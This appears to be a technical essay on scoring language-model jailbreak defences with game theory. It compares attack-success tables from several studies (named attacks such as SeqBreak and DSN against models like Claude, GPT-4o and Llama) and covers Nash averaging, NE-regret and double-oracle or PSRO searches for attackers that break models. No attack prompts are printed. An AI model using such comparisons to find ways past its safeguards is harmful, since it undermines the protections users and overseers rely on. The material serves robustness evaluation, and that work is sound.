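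The defences and attackers in that table were also less varied than they look. Four of the seven safeguards blocked almost none of the prompts and left the model's replies unchanged, so they were nearly the same as the unprotected model. All eight searches used the same method. Excluding the guard model, prompts aimed at a particular safeguard succeeded against it 71.7% of the time, compared with 69.5% for prompts aimed at something else.

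A different kind of attacker gave a different picture. Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the test with a language model that revises its own prompts. These are some of the success rates, in percent:

| Safeguard | Automated search | Language-model attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 3 | 19 |
| Voting over altered copies of the prompt | 65 | 19 |
| Prompt that encourages refusal | 75 | 7 |
| None | 74 | 22 |

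The encouraging prompt did nothing against the first attacker but was the best safeguard against the second. The search tried a median of 720 candidates per request and the language model only 24, which may explain why most rates fell but can't explain why the rate against the guard model rose. In the full table of seven safeguards and the unprotected model, the attacker explains 63% of the variance, the defence 19% and their interaction 18%. The interaction is about as large as the general difference between defences, and the 0.7% figure applies only to attackers that share one method.

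*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested a much wider range of attackers, running 19 attacks against six models with 100 harmful requests per pairing. The Adaptive attack succeeded on 2% of requests against Llama 2 and 100% against Llama 3, while DSN succeeded on 97% against Llama 2 and 30% against Llama 3. Splitting the variance in the whole table in the same way attributes 52% to the models, 23% to the attacks and 25% to the interaction. Sampling error would account for only about a fiftieth of that interaction. Entries near 0% and 100% probably account for more, since most of the attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against Vicuna, the weakest model. The attacks also had different query budgets, which affects the share of variance attributed to the attacks.

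In ten of the 15 pairs of models, which model does better depends on the attack. In six of those pairs, each model beats the other by at least 20 points on some attack, a difference too large to attribute to noise.

Luo and Han also tested 15 defences and found that none was best in every respect. They cite two earlier comparisons, each of nine defences, that found the same. This doesn't show that reversals are common, because a defence is no longer best against every attack if another does better against just one. The finding also covers usefulness and cost, not just attack success.

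### How often the definitions disagree

Reversals are common in Luo and Han's table, yet all three definitions put the same model first. Claude Sonnet 4 has the lowest average, at 9.7%, and the lowest worst case, at 60%. Its worst case comes from an attack called SeqBreak, against which every other model does worse. The equilibrium therefore puts all its weight on SeqBreak, and Claude comes first under N as well. GPT-4o, the runner-up on average, does clearly better than Claude only against Adaptive. A forecast would need to give Adaptive more than 41% of the weight to put GPT-4o ahead, if the rest were spread evenly over the other attacks.

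The same is true of the guard model in the safeguards study. It has a lower average than the prompt that encourages refusal (11% against 41%) and a lower worst case (19% against 75%). The prompt would be better only for someone who expected the language-model attacker to make more than 86% of the attacks.

A simple calculation shows when the average and the worst case disagree. With equal weights on the attackers, call W(m) − E(m) the model's peak, meaning how far its worst result lies above its average. If one model has a lower average than another, it has a higher worst case only if its peak is higher by more than the gap between the averages. In the table below, the first model in each pair has the lower average, and all figures are in percentage points:

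| Pair | Gap between averages | First model's peak minus second's | Do E and W disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 and D3, invented table | 10.0 | 25.0 | Yes |
| o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, survey by Xu and colleagues | 6.8 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, Luo and Han | 20.9 | −17.1 | No |
| Guard model and encouraging prompt, Alotaibi and Ahmed | 30.0 | −26.0 | No |
| Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, Franco's study | 3.0 | −0.5 | No |

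These pairs are not a random sample, so they don't show how often disagreements occur in general, but they do suggest where to expect them. When one model is far ahead on average, an unusually bad result against one attacker often doesn't change which model is chosen. Models near first place tend to have closer averages, so a modest interaction between model and attacker can reverse their order, as it did for o1-mini and Gemini.

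The mix of attackers also affects how many reversals a test reveals. Variants of one method tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses, so adding more of them will reveal few. An attacker built for one model can raise that model's peak a lot but barely change its average. The program that beat KataGo but rarely beat Leela Zero was this kind of attacker.

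## How does an equilibrium mixture of attackers serve as a yardstick?

An average over attackers needs a weight for each one, and a tester often has little evidence for choosing those weights. The equilibrium score instead uses weights computed from the loss table. Researchers in automated trading developed the method for a similar problem, since a bidding program that makes money against one set of rivals may lose money against another.

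### From simulation to equilibrium

Researchers began to estimate the payoffs of games by simulation around 2000. According to the survey by Wellman and colleagues, a group at IBM studied pricing and bidding games with up to twenty players and three strategies. Wellman later named the approach empirical game-theoretic analysis. For a loss table, it has five steps:

1. Choose the models and attackers to compare.
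2. Run every attacker against every model many times.
3. Average the results of each pairing to estimate its attack success rate.
4. Solve the resulting game for a Nash equilibrium.
5. Score each model against the attackers' equilibrium mixture.

Simulating a game with more than two players can take a lot of work. Wellman, Sodomka and Greenwald (2012), in *Self-Confirming Price Prediction Strategies for Simultaneous One-Shot Auctions*, studied auctions in which bidders make sealed offers for several goods at once. Each of their five set-ups had three to eight bidders and 29 to 34 bidding strategies, which gave far too many combinations to test them all. They simulated between 608 and 13,197 combinations per set-up, in one case only 0.03% of the total, and ran each at least a million times. They used provisional results to decide which combinations to simulate next.

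A loss table is simpler, because each cell involves one model and one attacker. The invented table has only six cells, and solving it takes a few lines. Let w again be a1's share of attacks, so that D1, D2 and D3 fail 60 − 50w, 20 + 50w and 45 percent of the time. A defender who knew w would pick the model with the lowest rate, so the attackers want the w that makes the lowest rate as high as possible:

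| Share of a1 (w) | D1 | D2 | D3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | 45 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 50 | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 40 | 40 | 45 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 50 | 45 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 60 | 45 | 20 |

The lowest rate is highest where the success rates against D1 and D2 are equal. Setting 60 − 50w = 20 + 50w gives w = 0.4, so q* = (0.4, 0.6) and the value of the game is 40. The defender's mixture can be found the same way. If D1 handles a share x of requests and D2 handles the rest, a1 succeeds at a rate of 70 − 60x and a2 at a rate of 20 + 40x. Both rates are 40 when x = 0.5.

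For a larger table, a computer can solve the same problem as a linear program. It finds non-negative weights q(a) that add up to one and make v as large as possible, subject to

sum over a of q(a) × L(m,a) ≥ v for every model m.

The largest possible v is the value of the game.

### Ranking the strategies outside the equilibrium

An equilibrium usually contains only a few of the strategies tested. In the auction study, only seven of the 44 strategies had weight in any equilibrium the researchers found. The other 37 differed in quality, so a researcher also needs a way to rank them.

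Jordan, Kiekintveld and Wellman, in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the TAC Supply Chain Game*, faced this problem in 2007 with a tournament for programs that manage a simulated supply chain. A program's success in such a tournament depends on which rivals it meets. They proposed ranking each program by how well it does when everyone else plays an equilibrium. Jordan later defined NE-regret, the amount a player loses by switching from its equilibrium strategy to the one under evaluation while the others stay put. For a model in a loss table,

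NE-regret(m) = N(m) − v,

where v is the value of the game. D1 and D2 have an NE-regret of 40 − 40 = 0, and D3 has 45 − 40 = 5. NE-regret therefore ranks models in the same order as the equilibrium score N, but it also shows how far each one is from the best.

In the auction study, variants of one strategy that searches for the best bids made up most of the equilibrium in four of the five set-ups, and their NE-regret was low in the fifth. A simpler strategy did very well when goods were more valuable together but badly when they were interchangeable. A list of the equilibrium strategies wouldn't have shown how large these differences were.

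### Nash averaging and copies

Balduzzi and colleagues wanted to let evaluators include every available task and opponent without worrying about duplicates. Their method, Nash averaging, scores each entry in a results table by its average against an equilibrium mixture. For a loss table, this average is N.

Its main attraction is clone invariance, which means that copying an attacker or a model changes nobody's score. Suppose someone adds an exact copy of a2 to the invented table. The attackers can now divide a2's weight of 0.6 between the two copies however they like, and every division is an equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread:

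H(q) = −sum over a of q(a) × log q(a).

Here that means weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. D1's score is still 0.4 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.3 × 60 = 40, and D2 and D3 still score 40 and 45. Under an equal-weight average, adding the same copy changed the winner from D1 to D2.

The maximum-entropy rule always selects a single equilibrium mixture. This is because, in a two-player zero-sum game, any weighted average of two equilibrium mixtures is also an equilibrium mixture, and entropy has only one maximum on such a set.

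In practice, a tester measures each copy with some error. Suppose the copy of a2 appears, by chance, to succeed 62% of the time against D1 instead of 60%. All of a2's weight then moves to the copy, and the value of the game rises from 40 to 40.6. The scores change only slightly, even though a2 loses all its weight. However, an extra column can raise the value but never lower it, because it gives the attackers another option, so fifty noisy copies would probably make every defender look worse than one copy would.

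Balduzzi and colleagues tried Nash averaging on Atari video games, a standard test for game-playing agents. They took published scores on 54 games for 20 agents, including a human and a player that pressed buttons at random. Scores in different games have different units, so they rescaled each game's scores to run from 0 to 1. One side then chose a mixture of agents to get high scores, and the other chose a mixture of Atari games to keep the scores low.

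The human tied for first with the best agents. Balduzzi and colleagues took this as a sign that agents had not yet surpassed people, and had only seemed to because the set of games was skewed towards what agents do well.

The tie is weaker evidence than it sounds. All agents with weight in an equilibrium get the same score, so the human needed only to be useful enough on some hard games to enter the mixture. Balduzzi and colleagues also used an equilibrium from a standard solver without applying their own maximum-entropy rule. (The comparison is old in any case. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the usual human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard set.)

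### Why the leading models tie

D1 and D2 tie for the same reason. If D1 did better than D2 against q*, the defender would stop using D2, and q* would no longer be part of an equilibrium. All the models in the defender's mixture must therefore have the same N, and no model can have a lower one. A company choosing between D1 and D2 can't use the equilibrium score to decide which to buy.

Neither model alone could guarantee a failure rate as low as the tied score, either. The attackers chose q* against a defender who tosses a coin between D1 and D2, but D1 alone still has a worst case of 60. N can't exceed the worst-case score W, because the average of a row can't exceed its highest entry.

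The scores also depend on which other models are in the table. Suppose D2's developer withdraws it, leaving only D1 (10, 60) and D3 (45, 45). The defender can no longer use D2 to offset D1's weakness against a2, so it does best to use D3 every time, and the value rises to 45. Any w from 0 to 0.3 now gives an equilibrium mixture of attackers, because D1's failure rate stays at 45% or more and the defender gains nothing by switching to it.

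| Models in the table | Attackers' share of a1 | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1, D2 and D3 | 0.4 | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| D1 and D3, maximum entropy | 0.3 | 45 | – | 45 |
| D1 and D3, a2 only | 0 | 60 | – | 45 |

D3 moves from last place to joint first under the maximum-entropy rule, and to first under any of the other mixtures, although neither D3 nor any attacker has changed. D1's NE-regret is 0 in the second row and 15 in the third, so the size of its disadvantage also depends on the rule for choosing an equilibrium.

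Adding or removing a model matters only if it affects the defender's best mixture. D4, the model that a1 never beats and a2 beats 90% of the time, scores 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 90 = 54. The defender wouldn't use it, so adding it doesn't change q* or the other scores. Under minimax regret, adding D4 changed the winner from D3 to D1. The equilibrium score is harder to manipulate by adding bad models, but removing a good one can still reorder the rest.

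### When a small change moves the equilibrium

Measured success rates always contain some error, so a useful score shouldn't change much when those rates change slightly. The value of the game meets this requirement, because if every entry in the table is off by at most one percentage point, so is the value. Balduzzi and colleagues also proved that an equilibrium of the inaccurate table is nearly an equilibrium of the true one, since neither side could gain more than two points by switching. But small errors can still cause large changes in the equilibrium weights, and therefore in the scores of individual models.

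Their own example has three players, A, B and C. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 73% of the time. They then add a second pattern, in which A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, and multiply it by a number ε that sets its size. Scores are average log-odds of winning, so zero means even odds:

| Size of the second pattern (ε) | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | B's score |
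|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Just above 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

At ε = 0.5, A and C are evenly matched. If ε rises even slightly, A becomes the favourite against every opponent, so the equilibrium puts all its weight on A. B loses badly to A, and its advantage over C no longer counts, so B's score drops from even odds to the equivalent of an 18% chance of winning.

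A small change in one measurement causes a similar jump in the invented table once D2 is removed. With D3 at (45, 45), D1 and D3 tie at 45 under the maximum-entropy rule. If a1's measured success rate against D3 were 44% instead of 45%, the attackers would gain nothing by using a1 against D3, so they would use a2 every time and D1's score would rise from 45 to 60. At 46%, D1 and D3 would tie at 45.3.

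With 100 attempts per cell, the standard error of a 45% success rate is about five points. A tester could easily get any of these three results from the same model. It would be sensible to recalculate the equilibrium many times, varying the entries within their margins of error, and report the range of scores for each model instead of a single number.

### An attacker with no weight

The equilibrium score has a more serious defect for anyone who has to defend a single model. Add an attacker a3 that succeeds 15% of the time against D1 and D2 but 95% of the time against D3:

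| Model | a1 | a2 | a3 | Equal-weight average | Worst case W | Equilibrium N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 10 | 60 | 15 | 28.3 | 60 | 40 |
| D2 | 70 | 20 | 15 | 35.0 | 70 | 40 |
| D3 | 45 | 45 | 95 | 61.7 | 95 | 45 |

The defender still chooses D1 or D2 with equal probability. Against that mix, a3 succeeds only 15% of the time, compared with 40% for a1 and a2, so the attackers never use a3. The equilibrium stays at (0.4, 0.6, 0), and D3 still scores 45, although a3 now breaks it 95% of the time.

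This is a correct solution of the game. A defender free to choose among all three models would never pick D3, so an attacker who specialises in D3 would have no targets. But a score of 45 would badly mislead a company that has already deployed D3, because the equilibrium attackers have prepared for D1 and D2 with little regard for D3. In the same way, a specialised attacker like the program that beat KataGo could get no weight even though the tester had found it. This is a different problem from an attacker missing from the table.

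Removing D2 raises the weight of a3, which never worked well against D2, from zero to 16%. D1 alone is too weak against a2, so the defender needs D3 some of the time, and the attackers can exploit that. At the new equilibrium, a2 makes up the other 84% of attacks, and D1 and D3 tie at 52.9.

At the opposite extreme, if one attacker succeeds 95% of the time against every model, the models all get the same equilibrium score and the same worst-case score. An equal-weight average would still distinguish them.

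### Copies and importance

Ignoring copies is an advantage only if repetition carries no information. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, argue that it often does. Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a joint decision, and they treat each benchmark task as a voter who ranks the agents. An opinion should count for more when many voters share it. If a method treats a hundred identical tasks as one, an evaluator cannot give a task more weight by repeating it.

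They also object to how few tasks have any influence. They repeated the Atari exercise with eight agents, and then added a human and a random player:

| | Eight agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tied for first | A3C, Distributional DQN, Rainbow, Dueling | A3C, Distributional DQN, Rainbow, human |
| Games with weight | Assault 36%, Boxing 29%, Breakout 26%, Venture 9% | Montezuma's Revenge 40%, Breakout 39%, Gopher 17%, Asterix 3% |
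| Tied score | 0.389 | 0.425 |

Each equilibrium uses only four of the 54 games, and Breakout is the only game they share. Part of the change may come from the rescaling, because a new player can alter a game's highest or lowest score. Attack success rates already share a scale, so a loss table avoids that problem. All nine voting methods in the study ranked Rainbow first among the original eight agents, and Rainbow beat each of the others on most games.

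The results for language models were similar. On AgentBench, which tests models as agents in eight environments, the equilibrium put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping and the rest on household tasks. GPT-4 tied for first with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though it had come first in every environment except web shopping. Equilibrium weights can be just as lopsided for loss tables. In Luo and Han's table of 19 attacks, SeqBreak got all the weight, so the other 18 had no effect on any model's equilibrium score.

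Multiplying each attacker's column by the harm that a success does doesn't restore the missing weights. If a success by a2 does twice as much harm as one by a1, the entries for a2 become 120, 40 and 90, and the equilibrium weight on a2 falls from 0.60 to 0.43. The defender responds by using D2, which resists a2, 79% of the time instead of 50%. The attackers' weights have to make the expected harm equal under D1 and D2, and that now takes less weight on a2. A high weight in q* therefore doesn't mean that an attacker is especially dangerous.

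A better approach is to limit which mixtures the attackers may use. If the evaluator is confident that a1 makes at least half of all attacks, w can't go below 0.5. The attackers then choose exactly 0.5, at which D1 scores 35 and D2 and D3 score 45. This approach uses the same kind of information as the worst case over plausible weights, and it breaks the tie between D1 and D2. To keep copies from changing the result, the limit has to apply to a1 and all its variants together, so the evaluator again has to decide which attackers count as variants.

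Lanctot and colleagues prefer voting methods that ignore copies of agents but count copies of tasks. In the invented table, a1 ranks the models D1, D3, D2, and a2 ranks them in the opposite order. Adding a copy of a2 would give D2 a two-to-one majority over each rival. Counting the copy is right if it represents more attackers in the world, but wrong if a benchmark designer listed the same attacker twice. Voting also discards the size of the differences between models, so a model that is one point better against an attacker gets the same vote as one that is 60 points better.

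### Ratings for games with three players

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, argue that copying a task should not change an evaluation's results. Their concern is public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users submit prompts and compare the answers of two models. Anyone can submit the same prompt many times, so a method that ignores copied models but not copied prompts can still be manipulated.

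One method rates models with a three-player game. One player chooses a prompt, and the other two, the king and the rebel, each choose a model to answer it. The king gains when its model gives the better answer, and the rebel gains when the king loses. The prompt player gains when either answer is clearly better than the other. A model's rating is the king's expected change in payoff from switching to that model at equilibrium.

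Choosing an equilibrium is harder with three players because different equilibria can give different payoffs. The ordinary maximum-entropy rule is also no longer robust to copies of a choice. With two choices, A and B, the most even mixture gives each a weight of one half. After someone adds nine copies of B, the most even mixture gives B and its copies a combined weight of 10/11, and a search that starts from there may end at a different equilibrium. Liu and colleagues replaced ordinary entropy with a version that measures how similar two choices' results are and gives a group of copies a single share of the weight.

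They tested the ratings on 17 language models and 500 prompts, and then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Gemini had fallen well down the Elo ranking after 250 copies were added, but it was still first under the equilibrium ratings after 500. Gemini also judged every answer, so its first place is weak evidence of its quality. But both rankings used the same judge, so the choice of judge doesn't explain why only its Elo rank fell.

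Liu and colleagues also simulated developers who keep releasing whichever new model gets the highest rating. When the developers aimed for a high Elo rating, the models specialised in the skills most common in the prompts. When they aimed for a high equilibrium rating, the models improved across a wider range of skills. Copies may therefore need to have no effect on a rating used as a target, even if they should affect a rating used to predict everyday performance.

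Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid having to pick one equilibrium. They use coarse correlated equilibria, in which a shared random draw suggests a choice to every player. No player can gain on average by ignoring the draw and committing in advance to one fixed strategy. Each strategy's rating is what a player would gain by committing to it, which at equilibrium is zero or less:

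r(s) = average over draws of [payoff from s − payoff from the suggested choice].

A computer finds the draw that minimizes the largest of these gains, fixes the ratings of the strategies with that gain, and repeats this for the rest. The resulting ratings are unique, and copying a strategy doesn't change them. This holds for any number of players, whether or not the game is zero-sum. In a two-player zero-sum game, the ratings match Nash averages up to a constant. D1, D2 and D3 would be rated 0, 0 and −5, the negatives of their NE-regrets.

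Marris and colleagues applied the method to LiveBench, which tests language models on 18 tasks. Two players each choose a model, and a third is rewarded for choosing a task on which the two models' scores differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, all from 2024, tied for first. Each did well on a different task, such as writing code or summarising. Marris and colleagues consider the tie reasonable, because ranking specialists against each other requires a further assumption about which speciality matters more.

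For robustness, a third player of this kind would remove the influence of an attacker who beats every model 95% of the time, since that attacker's results don't help distinguish the models. But real attackers want to succeed, whether or not their attacks show which model is better. A three-player rating would therefore help compare models but would not estimate how often any of them will fail.

### Reporting regret beside the average

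In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) studied whether pricing algorithms that have never met would learn to keep prices high together. Each strategy combined a pretrained pricing policy with a rule for adapting it to a new opponent. They measured each strategy's equal-weight average profit against all the strategies in the table, on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 100 is the monopoly profit. They also measured its NE-regret at the maximum-entropy equilibrium.

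One of their experiments had twelve strategies. The table shows the one with the best average and the two with weight in the equilibrium:

| Strategy | Average profit | NE-regret (thousandths) | Equilibrium weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collusive, optimistic start, fast learning | 32.4 | 10.2 | 0% |
| Robust, pessimistic start, fast learning | 31.5 | 0 | 63% |
| Robust, pessimistic start, slower learning | 29.8 | 0 | 37% |

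The collusive strategy earns a lot from partners who cooperate, and an equal-weight average includes many of them. The strategies that remain at equilibrium are more robust and exploit the collusive strategy. Its lead on the average is within the margin of error, but its regret is clearly above zero. A reader who saw only the average might have picked it, though it does worst of the three against well-chosen opponents.

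The two measures also complement each other in the invented table. With a1 and a2 weighted equally, D1, D2 and D3 have averages of 35, 45 and 45 and regrets of 0, 0 and 5. The average distinguishes D1 from D2, which the equilibrium can't do, and the regret distinguishes D2 from D3. Adding a3 to the table raises D3's average from 45 to 61.7 but leaves its regret at 5. A reader who sees both numbers has a reason to check D3's individual entries, which include a 95 against a3.

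## What if the list of attackers is incomplete?

An equilibrium score covers only the models and attackers in the table. Suppose nobody has tested attacker a4, which succeeds 90% of the time against D1 and D2 in the invented table but only 30% of the time against D3:

| Model | a1 | a2 | a4 (untested) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 10 | 60 | 90 |
| D2 | 70 | 20 | 90 |
| D3 | 45 | 45 | 30 |

Without a4, the last column, the defender's equilibrium strategy is to choose D1 or D2 with equal probability, which fails 40% of the time. Against a4, that strategy fails 90% of the time. If a4 were included, the defender would use D3 for 77% of requests and split the rest equally between D1 and D2. The value of the game would be 43.8, and all three models would tie at that score, whereas D3 ranks last without a4.

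Game theorists call the table without a4 a restricted game, because it contains only some of the strategies in the full game. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) points out that a strategy that looks useless in a restricted game may belong to a cycle that researchers have only partly observed. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would drop rock, since it loses to paper and beats nothing. Rock becomes useful when scissors appears, just as D3 does when a4 appears. Nash averaging can't make up for a missing attacker, though it can ignore copies of attackers already in the table.

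### Inaccurate entries and missing attackers

A tester can measure the entries of a table inaccurately or leave out strategies altogether. Nash averaging's guarantee against inaccurate entries also holds for games with any number of players. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues, 2018) proves that if every payoff estimate is within ε of its true value, a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game is a 2ε-equilibrium of the true game, meaning that no player can gain more than 2ε by switching strategies.

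At an equilibrium of the estimated game, no player can raise their estimated payoff by switching. The true payoff from switching is at most ε higher than its estimate, and the true payoff from staying is at most ε lower, so the true gain from switching is at most 2ε.

The result has three conditions. The equilibrium of the estimated game must be exact, since any gain a player could still get by switching strategies adds to the bound. The error ε must cover every cell, including those the equilibrium never uses. The true game must have the same strategies as the estimated one.

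Tuyls and colleagues also work out how much data the guarantee needs. Suppose there are K payoffs to estimate, all between 0 and 1, with n independent attempts for each. Every error is below ε with confidence c if

n ≥ ln(2 / (1 − c^(1/K))) / (2ε²).

The paper's printed formula lacks the 2 inside the logarithm, but one of its worked examples includes it. The invented table without a4 has K = 6, because the attackers' gain in each cell is the defender's loss. A tester needs about 1,100 attempts per cell to keep every error below five percentage points with 95% confidence, and even then the bound allows a gain of ten points.

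Real data often fall far short of this. Tuyls and colleagues analyzed three versions of AlphaGo, with 63 to 133 games between each pair. They had 78% confidence that nobody could gain more than 30 percentage points by switching from the equilibrium. In a small table for Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards, they had 100 samples per cell but would have needed 886,000 to keep errors below 0.05 chips with 95% confidence.

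More data on the listed attackers can't protect against a missing one. Even if the entries for a1 and a2 were exact, making ε zero, the attackers would still gain 50 points by switching to a4. Filling the missing column with guesses doesn't help either. A guess of 50% in each cell could be wrong by 50 points, and the bound would then allow a gain of 100 points, the largest possible.

### When the equilibrium is the worst choice

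Sometimes the equilibrium of a restricted game is the worst possible choice from it. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, give an example with three strategies. The entries are the row player's payoffs, and the column player gets the opposite:

| | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| s2 | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| s3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

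Researchers who knew only s1 and s2 would see that s2 beats s1, so at equilibrium both players use s2. In the full game, each player could then gain 5 by switching to s3, for a total regret of 10. If both played s1, each could gain only 2, for a total of 4. If the players put weights p and q on s2 and the rest on s1, their total regret is 4 + 3p + 3q, which is highest at the equilibrium and lowest when both play s1.

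Wang and colleagues recommend judging a set of strategies by its minimum-regret constrained profile, which Patrick Jordan and others introduced in 2010. This is the combination of known strategies, possibly mixed, with the lowest total regret in the full game. Its regret can't rise when researchers add a strategy, and it reaches zero exactly when the set contains an equilibrium of the full game. Wang and colleagues tested five samples from Kuhn poker, an even simpler card game, with five strategies per player. The lowest regret they could find averaged 0.32, compared with 0.58 for the equilibria of the same restricted games.

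In the invented table with a4 missing, the equilibrium has a total regret of 50, because the attackers could switch to a4. The minimum-regret profile keeps the attackers' weights of 0.4 and 0.6 but has the defender use D3 for 77% of requests, which lowers the total regret to 3.8. Nobody can calculate this profile without a4's column. It is therefore useful for comparing research methods on games small enough to solve, but a tester who doesn't know which attackers are missing can only approximate it by searching for them.

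### Solve, respond, add and repeat

The standard way to search is the double oracle algorithm, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues published in 2003. It starts with a few strategies for each side and finds the equilibrium of that restricted game. It then looks through the full game for each side's best response to the other's equilibrium mixture, adds any that does better than the current mixture, and solves the larger game. Starting from D1 and a1, it would go through five rounds:

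| Round | Models | Attackers | Value | Better response for attackers | Better response for defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D1 | a1 | 10 | a4 (90) | None |
| 2 | D1 | a1, a4 | 90 | None | D3 (30) |
| 3 | D1, D3 | a1, a4 | 39.5 | a2 (47.4) | None |
| 4 | D1, D3 | a1, a2, a4 | 45 | None | D2 (35 or less) |
| 5 | D1, D2, D3 | a1, a2, a4 | 43.8 | None | None |

In round 3, for example, the defender uses D1 16% of the time and D3 the rest. This limits a1 and a4 to a 39.5% success rate, but a2 succeeds 47.4% of the time, so the algorithm adds a2. The value fluctuates before it settles, so a tester who stopped early could report almost anything between 10% and 90%.

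When neither side has a better response anywhere in the full game, the current pair of mixtures is a Nash equilibrium of that game. If the number of strategies is finite, the algorithm must eventually reach such an equilibrium, because every earlier round adds at least one new strategy. This argument requires accurate payoffs and an exact best response chosen from all possible strategies.

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, extend this method to games with too many strategies to search one by one. Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced PSRO in 2017. As Wang and Wellman (2023) describe it in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, each round has four steps:

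1. Estimate the payoffs of the current strategies against each other by simulation.
2. Choose a mixture of strategies for each player, such as the equilibrium, as a target.
3. Train a new strategy for each player against the other's target by reinforcement learning.
4. Add the new strategies and simulate the missing cells.

It is often better to train against a mixture other than the exact equilibrium. An equilibrium mixture can give most opponents no weight, so a strategy trained against it may do badly against those opponents. Wang and Wellman stop the solver before it reaches the exact equilibrium, so those opponents keep some weight. In two-player Leduc poker, this lowered regret much faster than the alternatives they tested. Their approximate equilibria also tended to have lower regret in the full game than exact ones.

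### When a search finds nothing

When PSRO stops, that is weaker evidence that no better attacker exists than when the double oracle algorithm stops, because reinforcement learning only approximates a best response. If training finds no better attacker, there may be none, or the training may have been too short or started in the wrong place. Trained attackers also tend to settle on a narrow range of methods. In the Gemini evaluation, one attacker never succeeded against Gemini 2.5, and a tester who had only that attacker might have concluded that the model was safe. Running the same search on a model with a known weakness would help, because if the search misses that weakness, its failure to break other models is little evidence that they are robust.

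A large collection of opponents doesn't solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues pooled the strategies from nine runs of PSRO on Leduc poker, 1,350 for each player. They measured regret once with players allowed to switch only to strategies in the pool, and once with players allowed to switch to the true best response, which can be calculated in a game this small. Some mixtures with high true regret had low regret within the pool. Strategies trained against an equal-weight mix of opponents had higher true regret than the others but lower regret within the pool, so ranking the methods by regret within the pool put them in the wrong order.

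The choice of target can also slow the search down. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, studied rules that choose a target using only the restricted game's payoffs. They proved that for every such rule, there are games of any size in which the search either never reaches an equilibrium or reaches one only after adding every strategy, even with exact best responses.

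Their own variant, Global PSRO, trains responses to several targets at once, one from a standard rule and the others random. It then estimates how good the whole set would be with each response added, and keeps the best one. The yardstick is population exploitability, which is the lowest exploitability that any mixture of the set's strategies can achieve in the full game. (Zhang and colleagues average the two players' gains from switching, so this is half the regret of the minimum-regret profile.)

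They tested it on a 13-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game. After 153.6 million steps, the estimated population exploitability was 0.046, compared with 0.193 for PSRO with the equilibrium as its target and 0.132 for the best of the 13 alternatives. One of the alternatives did better early in training. In Kuhn poker, PSRO with the equilibrium target was sometimes slightly better, as one might expect in a game where a few strategies cover most of what matters.

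The Goofspiel figures are estimated using a learned best response. A weak response makes the estimate too low, and a badly chosen mixture makes it too high. Population exploitability can't rise as a set grows, but Global PSRO's average rose from 0.056 at 76.8 million steps to 0.084 at 96 million. That rise is probably estimation error, and it's more than half the size of the final score. Global PSRO's lead over ordinary PSRO is much larger, so it looks more secure.

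### Measuring a whole set of strategies

Exploitability is usually computed for one pair of mixtures, so it can misrepresent the sets they come from. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one player has rock, paper and scissors and the other has only rock. At equilibrium the first player always plays paper. The best reply to paper is scissors, and the best reply to rock is paper. Each earns 1, for a total exploitability of 2, so both players look equally exploitable even though the first player's set is already complete.

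They instead propose population effectivity, the payoff that a set's best mixture guarantees against every opponent in the full game. The player with all three strategies can guarantee 0, the best possible result, and the player with only rock can guarantee −1. Higher is better, unlike for population exploitability, which researchers also abbreviate as PE. Adding a strategy can't lower a set's effectivity, but it can raise or lower the exploitability of the equilibrium mixture.

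The two measures can give very different results. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, rewarding new strategies for behaving differently from old ones raised exploitability from 13.2 to 41.1 (in hundredths of a point), but effectivity against the strongest opponents barely changed, from −12.5 to −12.6. The set was about as capable as before, but its equilibrium mixture was a poor way to use it.

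Balduzzi and colleagues had proposed relative population performance in their 2019 paper. It is the payoff of one set against another when both use their equilibrium mixtures, which for a loss table is simply the value of the game. The table below applies all four measures to defences, with a1 and a2 as the tested attackers and a4 as the missing one. For exploitability it adds up both sides' gains, and it states effectivity as a failure rate, so lower is better in every row:

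| Measure | Set with D1 and D2 | Set with D1, D2 and D3 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative population performance against a1 and a2 | 40 | 40 |
| Exploitability of the equilibrium | 50 | 50 |
| Population exploitability | 50 | 3.8 |
| Population effectivity, as a failure rate | 90 | 43.8 |

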